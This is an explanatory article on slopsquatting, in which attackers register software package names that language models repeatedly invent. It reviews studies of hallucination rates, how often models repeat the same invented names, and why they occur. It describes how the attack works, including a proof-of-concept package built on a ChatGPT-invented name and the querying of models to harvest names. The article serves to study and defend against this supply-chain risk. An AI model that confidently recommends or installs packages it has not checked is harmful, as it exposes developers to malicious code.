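# How attackers exploit predictable AI errors: invented package names, web addresses and APIs

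## How can a model's mistake become an attack?

Slopsquatting means registering a software package under a name that language models tend to invent, so that people who follow a model's advice install the attacker's code. It belongs to a wider family of attacks in which a language model regularly sends users to something that does not exist, such as a package, web address or code repository, and an outsider claims the name before the users arrive. Researchers call these invented names "hallucinated". An invented name is harmless as long as nobody owns it, and the danger comes from the way programmers obtain other people's code.

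### Packages, registries and package managers

Programmers seldom write a whole program themselves. To read a spreadsheet or draw a chart, they use a package, which is a bundle of reusable code that somebody else has published under a name. A registry is a public catalogue of packages. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript programmers use npm. The independent researcher Churilov (2026) reports in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that PyPI has about 857,000 registered names and npm has about 4.2 million.

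A package manager is a program that fetches and installs packages. Python's is pip; in JavaScript, npm is the name of both the registry and the command-line tool. A programmer types a command such as `pip install` followed by a name. The package manager looks up that exact name, then downloads and installs what it finds, along with any other packages it needs (its dependencies). In *Dependency Confusion*, the security researcher Alex Birsan (2021) described a fascination with "the level of trust we put in a simple command" like this.

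Package names are easy to get wrong. The Python Packaging User Guide distinguishes the distribution package, which a user downloads, from the import package, which a program loads. The two can have different names, so the name that loads a package may be the wrong one for installing it. For instance, programmers install scikit-learn but load it as sklearn.

Installing a package can also run its author's code. According to pip's *Secure installs*, installation involves running arbitrary code from the packages by default. However, pip only unpacks a ready-built package, known as a wheel, as Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains. A source package has to be built first, and the build can execute any code the author put there. A single source package anywhere among the dependencies is enough for such code to run.

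npm used to run authors' installation scripts automatically too. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the end of that default, and since version 12 came out in July 2026 users have had to approve such scripts first. Attackers had liked install scripts, GitHub noted, because the malware did not have to wait for anyone to use the package. The new default removes that shortcut, but people install packages in order to use them. In August 2026 attackers put almost 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, and these ran as soon as a program loaded them, with no install script at all, as Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reported.

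Neither registry reviews first uploads, and anyone with an email address can publish, as Churilov points out. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, however, a PyPI publisher needs a verified email address and two-factor authentication, and the registry refuses names that belong to Python's standard library, that look confusingly like an existing project, or that its administrators have barred. When an owner deletes a project, any other user can take the name. PyPI's newer checks reject badly formed files and disposable email addresses, but they reveal little about what the code does.

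PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the number of new projects at 700 to 800 a day. That volume makes review hard, and the registry depends on researchers and users to report malware after it has gone up. In the incident, attackers used stolen credentials to add malware to litellm, a package with some 15 to 20 million installations a week. The first report came after 79 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the releases after about two and a half hours. By then users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. People would presumably take longer to report malware in a little-known package.

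### Why models name things that do not exist

A language model working without a search tool generates a package name the same way it generates other text, by predicting what is likely to come next based on patterns in its training data, rather than by looking the package up. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package management, notes that only some of these predictions match real packages.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account in two stages. The first concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings, from examples, but it can't work out arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from general knowledge. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only this initial training should get at least 20%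 of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

Their proof ties producing statements to judging them. Suppose someone used the model's probabilities to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid and invalid statements. Then, roughly,

rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

The full inequality subtracts two correction terms. One is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model that cannot tell true from false in some area will therefore also produce falsehoods there.

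The second stage explains why later training does not remove the habit. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so developers who tune models for these tests end up rewarding confident guesses.

Kalai and colleagues wrote about birthdays and dissertation titles, but their account also applies fairly well to package names. A package's name usually hints at its purpose, so a plausible one is easy to compose, but the developer's choice among several plausible names is close to arbitrary.

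Models often invent the same package name repeatedly, which matters a great deal for security. By contrast, when Kalai and colleagues asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) attributes invented names to the randomness with which models choose words, but randomness alone would make the names vary as the dates did, so something else must make certain wrong names more likely.

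Churilov suggests two causes but tested neither. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and AI companies collect much of the same public text, so their models learn the same wrong names. The second is that models apply naming conventions too broadly. Ember, a framework for building web applications, has modules with names such as `@ember/service`. These look like separate npm packages, and models tell users to install them, but Ember ships them only inside its main package.

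### From a question to an installation

The first public warning came on 6 June 2023, when Bar Lanyado (2023) described an experiment for the security company Vulcan Cyber in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* The team asked ChatGPT common programming questions and checked whether the packages it recommended existed. For more than 80 of 227 questions about Python, ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, recommended at least one package that did not exist.

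Lanyado then tested one invented npm name, here called X, which ChatGPT had recommended in answer to an ordinary question. A programmer who tried to install X that day would have got an error from npm and lost a minute or so. Lanyado next published a package called X that did nothing except report which computer had installed it. Posing as an unsuspecting user, the team asked ChatGPT a similar question, and it again recommended X. This time the package installed and sent its report.

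ChatGPT made the same mistake both times, and only the registry had changed in between. The researchers played both attacker and victim, so the experiment showed that the steps of the attack work together, but not whether strangers would fall for it. Lanyado later tested that with a harmless package called huggingface-cli, which drew 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

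### Four conditions for an exploitable error

The demonstration worked because the model repeatedly gave the same wrong name, an outsider could claim that name, and somebody acted on it without checking. If any of these conditions is missing, the error is a bug but can't become an attack.

If a model names a real package, an attacker has nothing to register and must instead break into the publisher's account or steal credentials, as happened with litellm. Confirming that a name is wrong takes some care. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov listed as invented 26 names that turned out to come from correct code, where the program loaded a real package by its module name. Such a name becomes dangerous only when a model or a confused user puts it in an install command.

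An attacker can exploit a model's mistake if the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues compare the situation to a car navigation system that sends a driver to an empty field. A robber gains nothing by waiting there unless the system sends other drivers to the same field. Similarly, an attacker gains nothing by registering a package name that a model invents only once. If the same names keep recurring, the error rate doesn't have to be high. The five 2026 models that Churilov tested invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and uploads to a registry are free. Churilov estimates that querying models on the scale of that study, about 200,000 answers, costs roughly $1,160.

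Attackers cannot register some of the wrong names that models repeat. Ember's module names start with a prefix that belongs to the Ember organisation on npm, so no outsider can publish under them. PyPI's administrators have barred the name `requirements.txt` because people often type `pip install requirements.txt` when they mean to install the packages listed in that file. A model could repeat either mistake indefinitely and its users would see nothing worse than an error message. Similarly, calling an invented function in a real package crashes the program, but there is no registry where an outsider could publish the missing function.

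Lastly, somebody has to install the package without a proper check. Looking the name up in the registry exposes the model's error at first, but the lookup succeeds once an attacker has registered the name. Spracklen and colleagues warn that comparing a model's suggestions with a list of existing packages fails for this reason, and that an attacker can add convincing documentation and a matching code repository. Lanyado advised looking at a package's creation date, download count and any comments, which would be harder for an attacker to fake for a new package than a registry entry.

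### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting

Attackers exploited confusion over package names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that differs by one or two characters from a popular package's name and waits for a programmer to mistype it. According to PyPI's report, most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, either typosquats or packages that the attacker plans to persuade others to install.

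Dependency confusion works even when the programmer types the right package name. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and set up their package manager to check the public one as well. If a company has an internal package at version 1.2, an attacker can publish a package of the same name on the public registry and label it version 99. Some package managers, Nesbitt explains, then choose the higher version and fetch the attacker's package. Birsan, who made the technique public in February 2021, used it to get into the networks of more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, and earned over $130,000 in rewards. The companies had given permission, according to Duo's *Keeping dependencies straight in the software supply chain*.

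Slopsquatting relies on the model's error. The programmer copies the name correctly, and the package manager fetches the package with that name. A slopsquatter can find names by asking a model the questions that programmers ask, whereas Birsan had to search leaked files and error messages for internal names, one company at a time.

Lanyado thought attacks using invented names would be harder to spot than typosquatting, because defenders already knew how to detect typosquatting and an invented name need not imitate a real one. Later evidence only partly supports this. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 are one character edit away from a registered package, so they would look like ordinary typosquats to a registry even though nobody had mistyped anything.

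Attackers could also combine the techniques. A model trained on leaked company code might suggest the name of a real internal package, and an attacker could have already registered that name publicly. Nesbitt, who proposed the idea, called it speculative and knew of no cases.

In 2023, Lanyado called the problem "AI package hallucination". Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025, from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. According to Nesbitt, he and Larson were discussing registries' logs of failed lookups, which record the non-existent packages that people have tried to install and so reveal which invented names would be most worth squatting on, when he remarked that the practice needed a good name. Nesbitt posted Larson's word on the social network Mastodon and defined it as "the AI brother of typosquatting",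 a definition that Willison (2025) republished on 12 April.

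## How often do models name packages that do not exist?

In Lanyado's 2023 experiment, ChatGPT recommended at least one non-existent package for more than a third of the Python questions. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model, GPT-3.5, on far more questions and found that 5.76% of the Python packages it named did not exist. The first figure is a percentage of answers, while the second is a percentage of package names, and the two teams asked different questions. Published error rates run from 0.22% to 100%, and much of that range comes from what the researchers asked and counted.

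### How researchers measure the error rate

Researchers ask a model programming questions, extract the package names from its answers, and check whether each name exists in a registry. Their choices at each step affect the rate they measure.

Spracklen and colleagues took half of their questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, choosing the most upvoted ones under 240 topic tags. For the other half, they had a language model, Llama 2, turn descriptions of popular PyPI and npm packages into coding tasks, so each task had at least one real package that suited it. They found error rates about 10% higher for topics that were popular in 2023 than for older ones.

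Package names are hard to extract from a model's output. An install command contains the exact name that a package manager will look up, but models seldom write one. In GPT-4 Turbo's Python tests, only 1,381 of the 76,313 package names came from install commands. Import statements are much more common, but they give module names, which don't always match package names. Several packages can also contain modules with the same name.

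For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues asked the models for package names instead of reading them from import statements. They showed each piece of code to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. They also asked the model which packages would help with the original question. This imitates a user who gets an error message and asks what to install, but it also pushes the model to name something, because the instructions for the second question told it to return only a list of packages. GPT-4 Turbo named about four Python packages per piece of code.

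The last step is to look up each name in a downloaded list of existing packages, and the result depends on when the list was downloaded. A package published after the download will look invented, and an invented name that an attacker registered before the download will look real. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second problem by also counting a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned about it.

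A registry lookup also can't show whether an existing package is the right one. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a model that recommended a PyPI package for reading oscilloscope files. A package with that name exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A lookup would count this answer as correct.

A guessed package name should be more likely to match a real package by chance in a larger registry. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is one reason they found fewer invented names in JavaScript than in Python or Rust. When they ran their study, npm, the JavaScript registry, had about 3.4 million packages, while PyPI, for Python, had 605,000 and crates.io, for Rust, had 170,000. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and the registry.

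### Rates per mention and per answer

Suppose a model receives ten questions. It refuses two and answers three with code that needs no packages. The other five answers mention 20 packages, one of which doesn't exist. The model's error rate per mention is 1 in 20, or 5%. Its error rate per answer, the share of answers with at least one invented name, is 1 in 10 (10%) if refusals count as answers and 1 in 8 (12.5%) if they don't. When refusals count, a model can lower its rate per answer by refusing more questions, even if it gets no better at naming packages. Refusals don't affect the rate per mention, because they contain no package names.

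Longer lists of packages raise the rate per answer. If each name has the same chance *p* of being invented, independently of the others, then an answer with *k* names contains at least one invented name with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 5% of the packages a model names do not exist, and errors are independent, an answer that names one package has a 5% chance of including an invented one, and an answer that names five has about a 23% chance. Errors in the same answer probably tend to occur together, which would make the true figure for five packages lower. When many answers name no package, the rate per answer can be lower than the rate per mention.

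Some researchers also calculate the share of invented names for each question and then average the shares. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, report both this average and the overall share. For one small model, Qwen 1.5B, 63.1% of all the Rust packages named were invented, but the average per question was 39.8%. The average is lower because answers with long lists had more errors, and because an answer without any packages counts as zero.

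Most studies report the share of package mentions that are invented, which is easier to compare between models that write answers of different lengths. The share of answers that contain at least one invented package is more useful for a developer who installs everything an answer suggests, since one bad package is enough to cause harm.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, and later researchers use it as their baseline. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 models that anyone can download and run. All 16 wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, and together they produced 576,000 pieces of code. The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 of those cases the package did not exist, and these cases included 205,474 different invented names.

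The commercial models named a nonexistent package in an average of 5.2% of mentions, against 21.7% for the downloadable ones. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with error rates of 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B did worst, with 26.12% and 35.71%. These figures come from ordinary settings. At the highest temperature, GPT-3.5's error rate rose to 31.8%.

People often quote this study's figure of 19.7%, the share of all 2.23 million package names that were invented. It mostly describes the downloadable models, because OpenAI's three models supplied about 17% of the package names and less than 5% of the invented ones, by the paper's counts for each model. Most of the other models had 34 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, and the researchers chose them from a January 2024 leaderboard. So the figure was about four times too high for the best commercial models in 2024, and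 it is just as misleading for the leading models of 2026. Djire and colleagues still cite it in their 2026 paper to show how common the problem is.

### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the error rates in percent from the corrected November 2026 version, which replaces all earlier figures.

| Model | Per mention | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Per answer | Refusals |
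|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest error rate per mention and the lowest per answer. The main reason is that nearly a third of its answers were refusals, which here include empty answers and answers of "none". Without them, its rate per answer would be about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. With refusals counted, a user would see an invented package in roughly one in every 30 to 45 answers.

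All five rates per mention fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, is available for anyone to download, so the large gap between commercial and downloadable models has closed among the top models. The differences among the three models with the highest rates are not statistically significant.

In 2024, models invented package names more often in JavaScript (21.3% on average) than in Python (15.8%), but all five of the 2026 models do worse in Python. Churilov suggests, though nobody has tested this, that Python's package names are harder to guess because they mix underscores, hyphens and dots and often differ from the module names, while npm's follow a simpler pattern.

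The comparison with 2024 also differs by language. All five newer models invent package names less often than GPT-4 Turbo did in JavaScript (4.00%), but more often than it did in Python (3.59%). If the two studies are comparable, two years of progress reduced these errors in JavaScript but not in Python.

I would not be too sure that they are comparable, however.

The two studies use the same questions and the same unit, but Churilov took the package names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages. The answers in Churilov's study contain fewer than one package mention on average, compared with about four per piece of code for GPT-4 Turbo.

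The choice of method may well affect the results. The Stack Overflow questions produced higher error rates than the tasks based on package descriptions in 29 of the 30 tests in the 2024 study, but lower rates for every model in Churilov's study. One possible reason is that many Stack Overflow questions don't call for any package, and a model that has to list some anyway will name something doubtful. Together, the two studies support the claim that the best models' error rates have stayed at around 4% or 5%, but they don't establish a precise trend.

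Churilov's choice of models also limits the result, because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and ran with minimal reasoning to save money. The test questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the measured error rates too low. None of the tests covered agents that can look packages up. These five models, the latest from March 2026, appear to be the newest with published error rates for ordinary Python and JavaScript questions.

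### Real packages that looked invented

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave higher error rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%. Version 4 checked the names again and lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Added up over the five models, the number of invented mentions fell from 7,955 to 6,363, for these reasons:

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| The name was the import name of a real package | 906 |
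| The registry would not accept such a name | 305 |
| The package already existed when the model answered | 299 |
| The checks gave no clear result | 75 |
| Other | 7 |

More than half of the removed mentions came from correct code that imported a real package by its module name. Version 4 uses a public table to recognise these cases, matching about 1,157 common import names to their packages. Version 4 still counts such a name as invented if it appears in a model's install instructions.

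The existing packages looked invented because the earlier versions relied on lists of names from 2025, but the models answered in April 2026, after people had published many new packages. For version 4, Churilov queried the live registries instead, using two methods for each registry and repeating the checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all the checks agreed. Churilov also compared each existing package's creation date with the date of the model's answer, so a package registered afterwards still counts as invented.

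The invalid names, such as those containing spaces, were mistakes by the models or the extraction program, but nobody can register them.

The rates probably still contain errors in both directions. The table of import names leaves out rarer packages, which makes the rates too high. The extraction program misses some ways of installing packages, such as listing them in a separate file, and reads only the first package in each `pip install` command. Both gaps could make the rates too low.

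Another source of false positives is the standard library, the set of modules that comes with a programming language. Python's `math` module needs no installation and isn't on PyPI. Djire and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations counted such modules as invented packages. In their own tests with default settings, this mistake would have raised the average Python error rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov's figures were unaffected because none of the names counted as invented belonged to the standard library.

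### Smaller models and Rust

Small models still invent package names at the high rates seen in 2024. Djire and colleagues asked eight downloadable models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters to recommend Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust packages, and checked the names against registry lists from March 2026. Depending on the model, between 16.1% and 47.9% of the packages named did not exist. People run such models on their own computers to save money or keep their code private, so these rates matter even though larger models do much better.

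Djire and colleagues tested three model families at two sizes each, and in each family the larger version's error rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. But size is not a reliable guide, because Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer mistakes than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Churilov's tests.

Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that later training also affects how often a model invents packages. Three of the 11 models they tested build on the same 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. In Python, one invented packages in 25.93% of its answers, another in 4.84% and the third in 2.42%.

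These figures are rates per answer. Krishna and colleagues worded each of 13 tasks in seven ways and asked each question five times, which gave 455 answers per model and language. The tasks ranged from reading XML files to drawing graphics on a 1970s Tektronix computer, so some were much more obscure than a typical programmer's question. Some questions asked for five packages at once, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

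On average, 24.74% of Rust answers contained an invented package, compared with 23.14% for Python and 14.73% for JavaScript. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, had much lower rates but also did worst in Rust, with 10.99% against 3.52% in Python and 1.76% in JavaScript. To explain the Rust results, Krishna and colleagues point to the language's smaller registry and the smaller amount of Rust code that models have probably seen in training. They also extracted package names from import statements, so their Python figures may include some of the false positives that Churilov later had to remove.

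*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a high rate for newer commercial models as well. ("Crate" is Rust's word for a package.) It tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 Rust tasks and found that 22.23% of their package references were invented. Gemini had the lowest rate, at 16.18%, and Claude the highest, at 26.90%.

These numbers are a poor measure of the risk of slopsquatting. By the paper's own analysis, about 45% of the supposedly invented packages were real modules that the code referred to incorrectly. Some of those references may be correct, since Rust code can call a standard module by its short name after importing it. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which looks like the remains of a tab character rather than a model's mistake.

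Zheng and colleagues add that a reference in Rust source code doesn't download anything by itself. A developer first has to list the package in a separate project file. The study did not examine those files, so the 22% is better read as a measure of faulty references than of dangerous ones.

### When the user supplies the false name

The highest published rates come from tests where the question itself names a package that doesn't exist. Krishna and colleagues call these errors "induced", and call errors "natural" when the model comes up with the name. They found induced errors nearly twice as often as natural ones, though from far fewer attempts. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their questions, error rates rose by up to 45 percentage points.

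Dasu and colleagues built a benchmark of 270 requests that nobody could fulfil, including requests for non-existent packages and mathematically impossible algorithms. The right response is usually to say that the request can't be met. The researchers tested 17 downloadable models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses, and its judgements matched human labels in 94% of a sample of 138.

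Overall, the models produced made-up content for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Larger models were much better at recognising impossible algorithms, but only somewhat better at recognising non-existent packages and software features. On the 22 requests that named a non-existent npm or Rust package, the five largest models went along with the request 85% of the time, and the four smallest did so every time.

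These rates apply only when a user has already asked for a package that doesn't exist, so they are not everyday error rates. DeepSeek V3.2 went along with all 22 of these requests, but in Churilov's tests, where the questions contained no planted names, only 4.80% of the packages it mentioned were invented. To turn the 85% into an everyday rate, we would need to know how often users ask for non-existent packages, and none of these studies measured that.

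Dasu and colleagues also included 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and the models made things up in only 5% of their responses to these. They wrongly refused once in 1,547 attempts, so they were not overly cautious.

The models accepted a misspelled version of a real package name 14% of the time, compared with 94% for a plausible but non-existent npm package. The wording of the request also mattered. Across the whole benchmark, models made things up in 64% of cases when the user asked for an example for internal documentation, but in 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language.

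An attacker can't use this kind of test to find names that a model invents on its own, because the user supplies the false name. But the results show that models are unreliable for checking whether a name from elsewhere is real. If a developer copies an invented package name from one assistant and asks another how to use it, the second may well give instructions instead of a warning.

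## Do models repeat the same invented names?

How useful an invented name is to a slopsquatter depends on how often the model repeats it and whether other models invent it too.

### Asking the same question ten times

To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues randomly picked 500 questions that had led a model to invent a Python package. They asked each question ten more times and counted how often the original invented name came back. The test covered GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

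| Times the name came back in ten repeats | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| Ten | 43% |
| Two to nine | 15% |
| One | 3% |
| None | 39% |

The paper reports that 58% of the names came back more than once, and the two middle rows were calculated from that figure by subtraction. For all four models, the distribution peaked at zero and ten repeats. In a shorter article about the study, Spracklen and colleagues say that about 45% of the names were repeated every time and about 60% at least once.

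Suppose a model gives a certain name with probability *p* each time it answers a question, and that the answers are independent. The name then appears in all ten repeats with probability *p*^10 and in none of them with probability (1 − *p*)^10. At *p* = 0.5, each of these outcomes happens about once in 1,000 sets of ten repeats. Even at *p* = 0.9, the name appears all ten times in only 35% of sets. So most of the names in this test had a probability close to either 1 or 0.

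The sample favours names that models invent often, because a name had to appear once to be included in the test. The 43% figure therefore describes the invented names that users are likely to meet, rather than every name a model might invent, which makes it more useful for judging the risk of an attack.

Temperature settings may explain part of the pattern. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses its next word. In the main study, the downloadable models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, where a model nearly always picks the most likely word. If the repeat test used the same settings, an identically worded question would get a nearly identical list of packages every time, while names that depended on newly written code would vary more.

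*Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found large differences in how often models repeat invented names. It looked at skills, which are small bundles of written instructions that teach an AI agent (a model connected to tools) to do one task. Users install skills from public catalogues, much as programmers install packages, and models invent names for them too. The researchers sent 500 requests to seven systems, ten times each, and counted how often each system gave its most common invented name for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name 7.8 times out of ten on average, and all ten times in 53% of cases. The downloadable models gave theirs only 1.5 to 2.0 times. An attacker who saw Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent a skill name once could be fairly confident of seeing it again, but not if the name came from a downloadable model.

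Both experiments repeated each question word for word, which real users seldom do. Churilov's data give some indirect evidence about whether names recur across different questions, because each model answered each question only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 935 answers with an invented package, but these contained only 605 different names, so at least 330 of the answers repeated a name from its answer to another question.

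### The same names from different models

An attacker who registers a name that several models invent can reach users of all of them. In the 2024 study, however, 81% of the distinct invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models. This surprised Spracklen and colleagues because they had tested several versions of GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek, and versions of the same model presumably share much of their training data.

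Churilov, by contrast, found 104 names that all five of the 2026 models invented (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). These are called universal names.

Churilov also compared the models in pairs using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names that appear on both models' lists divided by the number of different names on the two lists combined. If one model invents the names A, B, C and D, and another invents C, D and E, they share two names out of five, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

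The most similar pair was DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 names out of 1,005, for a score of 0.342. The least similar was Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.173. The average was 0.219. That may sound low, but if two models invent equally many names and have a Jaccard similarity of *J*, the share of each model's names that the other also invents is

2*J* / (1 + *J*).

For the average pair, this comes to about 36%.

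The 2024 and 2026 findings are compatible. For example, five models might each invent 100 names, with ten common to all five and 90 that no other model invents. Together they would invent 460 different names, 450 of which (98%) would each come from only one model. An attacker could still choose from the ten names that all five invent.

The choice of models also affects how much overlap a study finds. Most of the models in the 2024 study were small and error-prone, and each one-off mistake added a name that only one model had invented. That study examined 76,489 invented Python names, while the five leading models Churilov tested invented 2,282 names in Python and JavaScript combined. Neither study reports the other's measure of overlap, so comparing them can't show whether models have become more alike.

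There is some reason to expect different models to invent the same names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on benchmark questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models did so more often. But benchmark questions usually offer only a few possible answers, so two models can easily pick the same wrong one by chance. This is much less likely with package names, because the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

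A count of distinct names also doesn't show how often each one comes up. The universal names are less than 5% of the names in Churilov's data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Each universal name came up 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for each of the others. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a name that comes up often has more chances to appear in every model's answers. Even so, when one of these models invented a package in the tests, there was roughly a two-in-five chance that the other four had also invented it.

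Yuan and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in invented skill names. Only 7.2% of these names came from more than one of the 12 systems they tested, but those names made up 15.3% of the invented recommendations.

The evidence is mixed on whether related models invent the same names. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested two GPT models and two based on Llama 3.1. The overlap in invented package names was 0.62% across all four models, 6.02% within the GPT family and 11.13% within the Llama family. Li and Gao suggest that models in the same family share similar training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also links a shared developer or architecture to more agreement on wrong answers.

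Churilov's results don't fit this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company, but their similarity of 0.176 was among the lowest, while the most similar pair came from two different companies. Churilov could not tell whether the models in that pair were trained on the same data or developed the same naming patterns separately.

### What invented names look like

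Researchers often describe an invented name by its edit distance from the nearest real one, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into the other. For example, "colour" and "color" are one edit apart. The table combines figures for Python from Spracklen and colleagues, for Rust from Zheng and colleagues, and for skills from Yuan and colleagues.

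| Edits from the nearest real name | Python packages | Rust packages | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% | 40.8% | 9.3% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% | 45.7% | 34.6% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | 13.5% | 56.1% |

Names in the top row look like misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues interpret a distance of three to five edits as a sign that the two names share a root word or an idea, which would include many blends of real names. Most names in the bottom row resemble no single real package and are closer to pure inventions. A fifth of the Python names were at least ten edits from any real package name.

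These categories are approximate, because edit distance measures differences in spelling, not where a name came from. The module name `sklearn` is five edits from the package name `scikit-learn`, but it is an abbreviation, not a blend. A name that joins two long real names can be many edits from both.

Zheng and colleagues think that Rust's more standardised naming may explain why its invented names are closer to real ones. In a third of cases, the invented name lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name had. However, they counted every occurrence of a name, while the Python study counted each name once, and they left out confusions between modules and packages. The Rust data also contain the leftover tab characters mentioned earlier, which can make a correct name look like a misspelling. The true difference between the languages may therefore be smaller.

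One of Churilov's examples shows how a blend can arise. OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software, publishes an npm package called `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Claude Haiku 4.5 used it correctly, but in the same answer it loaded `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which does not exist. The invented name follows the pattern of the real one, with a different kind of data and a different destination. As with Ember's module names, no outsider can register it. In another answer, the model invented `@opentelemetry/auto`, apparently by shortening the name of the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which it loaded on the next line.

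The 54 universal names that are a single edit from a registered package account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions of universal names. But these names may not derive from the packages they resemble. PyPI and npm together list about five million names, so many plausible short names are close to a registered one by chance. When Churilov allowed two edits instead of one, 81 of the 104 names had a match, too many for the test to be very informative.

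Other invented names come from the user's question. Li and Gao used BERT, an older language model that represents the meanings of words as numbers, to compare each invented package name with each word in the question. Depending on the model, 52% to 57% of the names were close in meaning to at least one word, and 5% to 11% copied one exactly. They conclude that models tend to focus on a single word when they invent a name. The evidence would be stronger if they had also compared the names of real packages with the questions, since a real package for reading XML files is also likely to have "xml" in its name.

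Models also borrow names from other programming languages. In the 2024 study, 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages on npm, while eight other registries together accounted for 0.8%. Spracklen and colleagues take this as a sign that models confuse Python with JavaScript. But some of the matches are probably coincidences, because npm is by far the largest of these registries. Zheng and colleagues found that 38.9% of the Rust names that models invented more than ten times, excluding module confusions, clearly came from another language or platform, such as Python or Windows.

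### Proposed causes

Spracklen and colleagues tested several settings that make a model discard unlikely words, and the error rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. This suggests that invented names don't come mainly from unlucky random choices. The researchers conclude that a model that always chose the most probable word would still invent packages.

The researchers also tested whether models were recalling packages that had once existed. They identified 12,871 packages that were available on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and later removed. Only 133 of the invented names (0.17%) matched one of these, so deleted packages explain almost none of the errors.

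#### Names in the training text

The best evidence about training text comes from *HALoGEN* (2025), which took invented package names from eight models and searched for them in the large collections of text used for training. In one case, about 72% of the names were there. A closer look at five names per model suggested several ways a wrong name could get into the data:

- It was a file inside somebody's own project, which the code loaded like a package.
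- It was a real package that the registry lists under a different name.
- It was a package that its developers had since abandoned.
- It was a function or class inside another package.
- It came from a program in a language other than Python.

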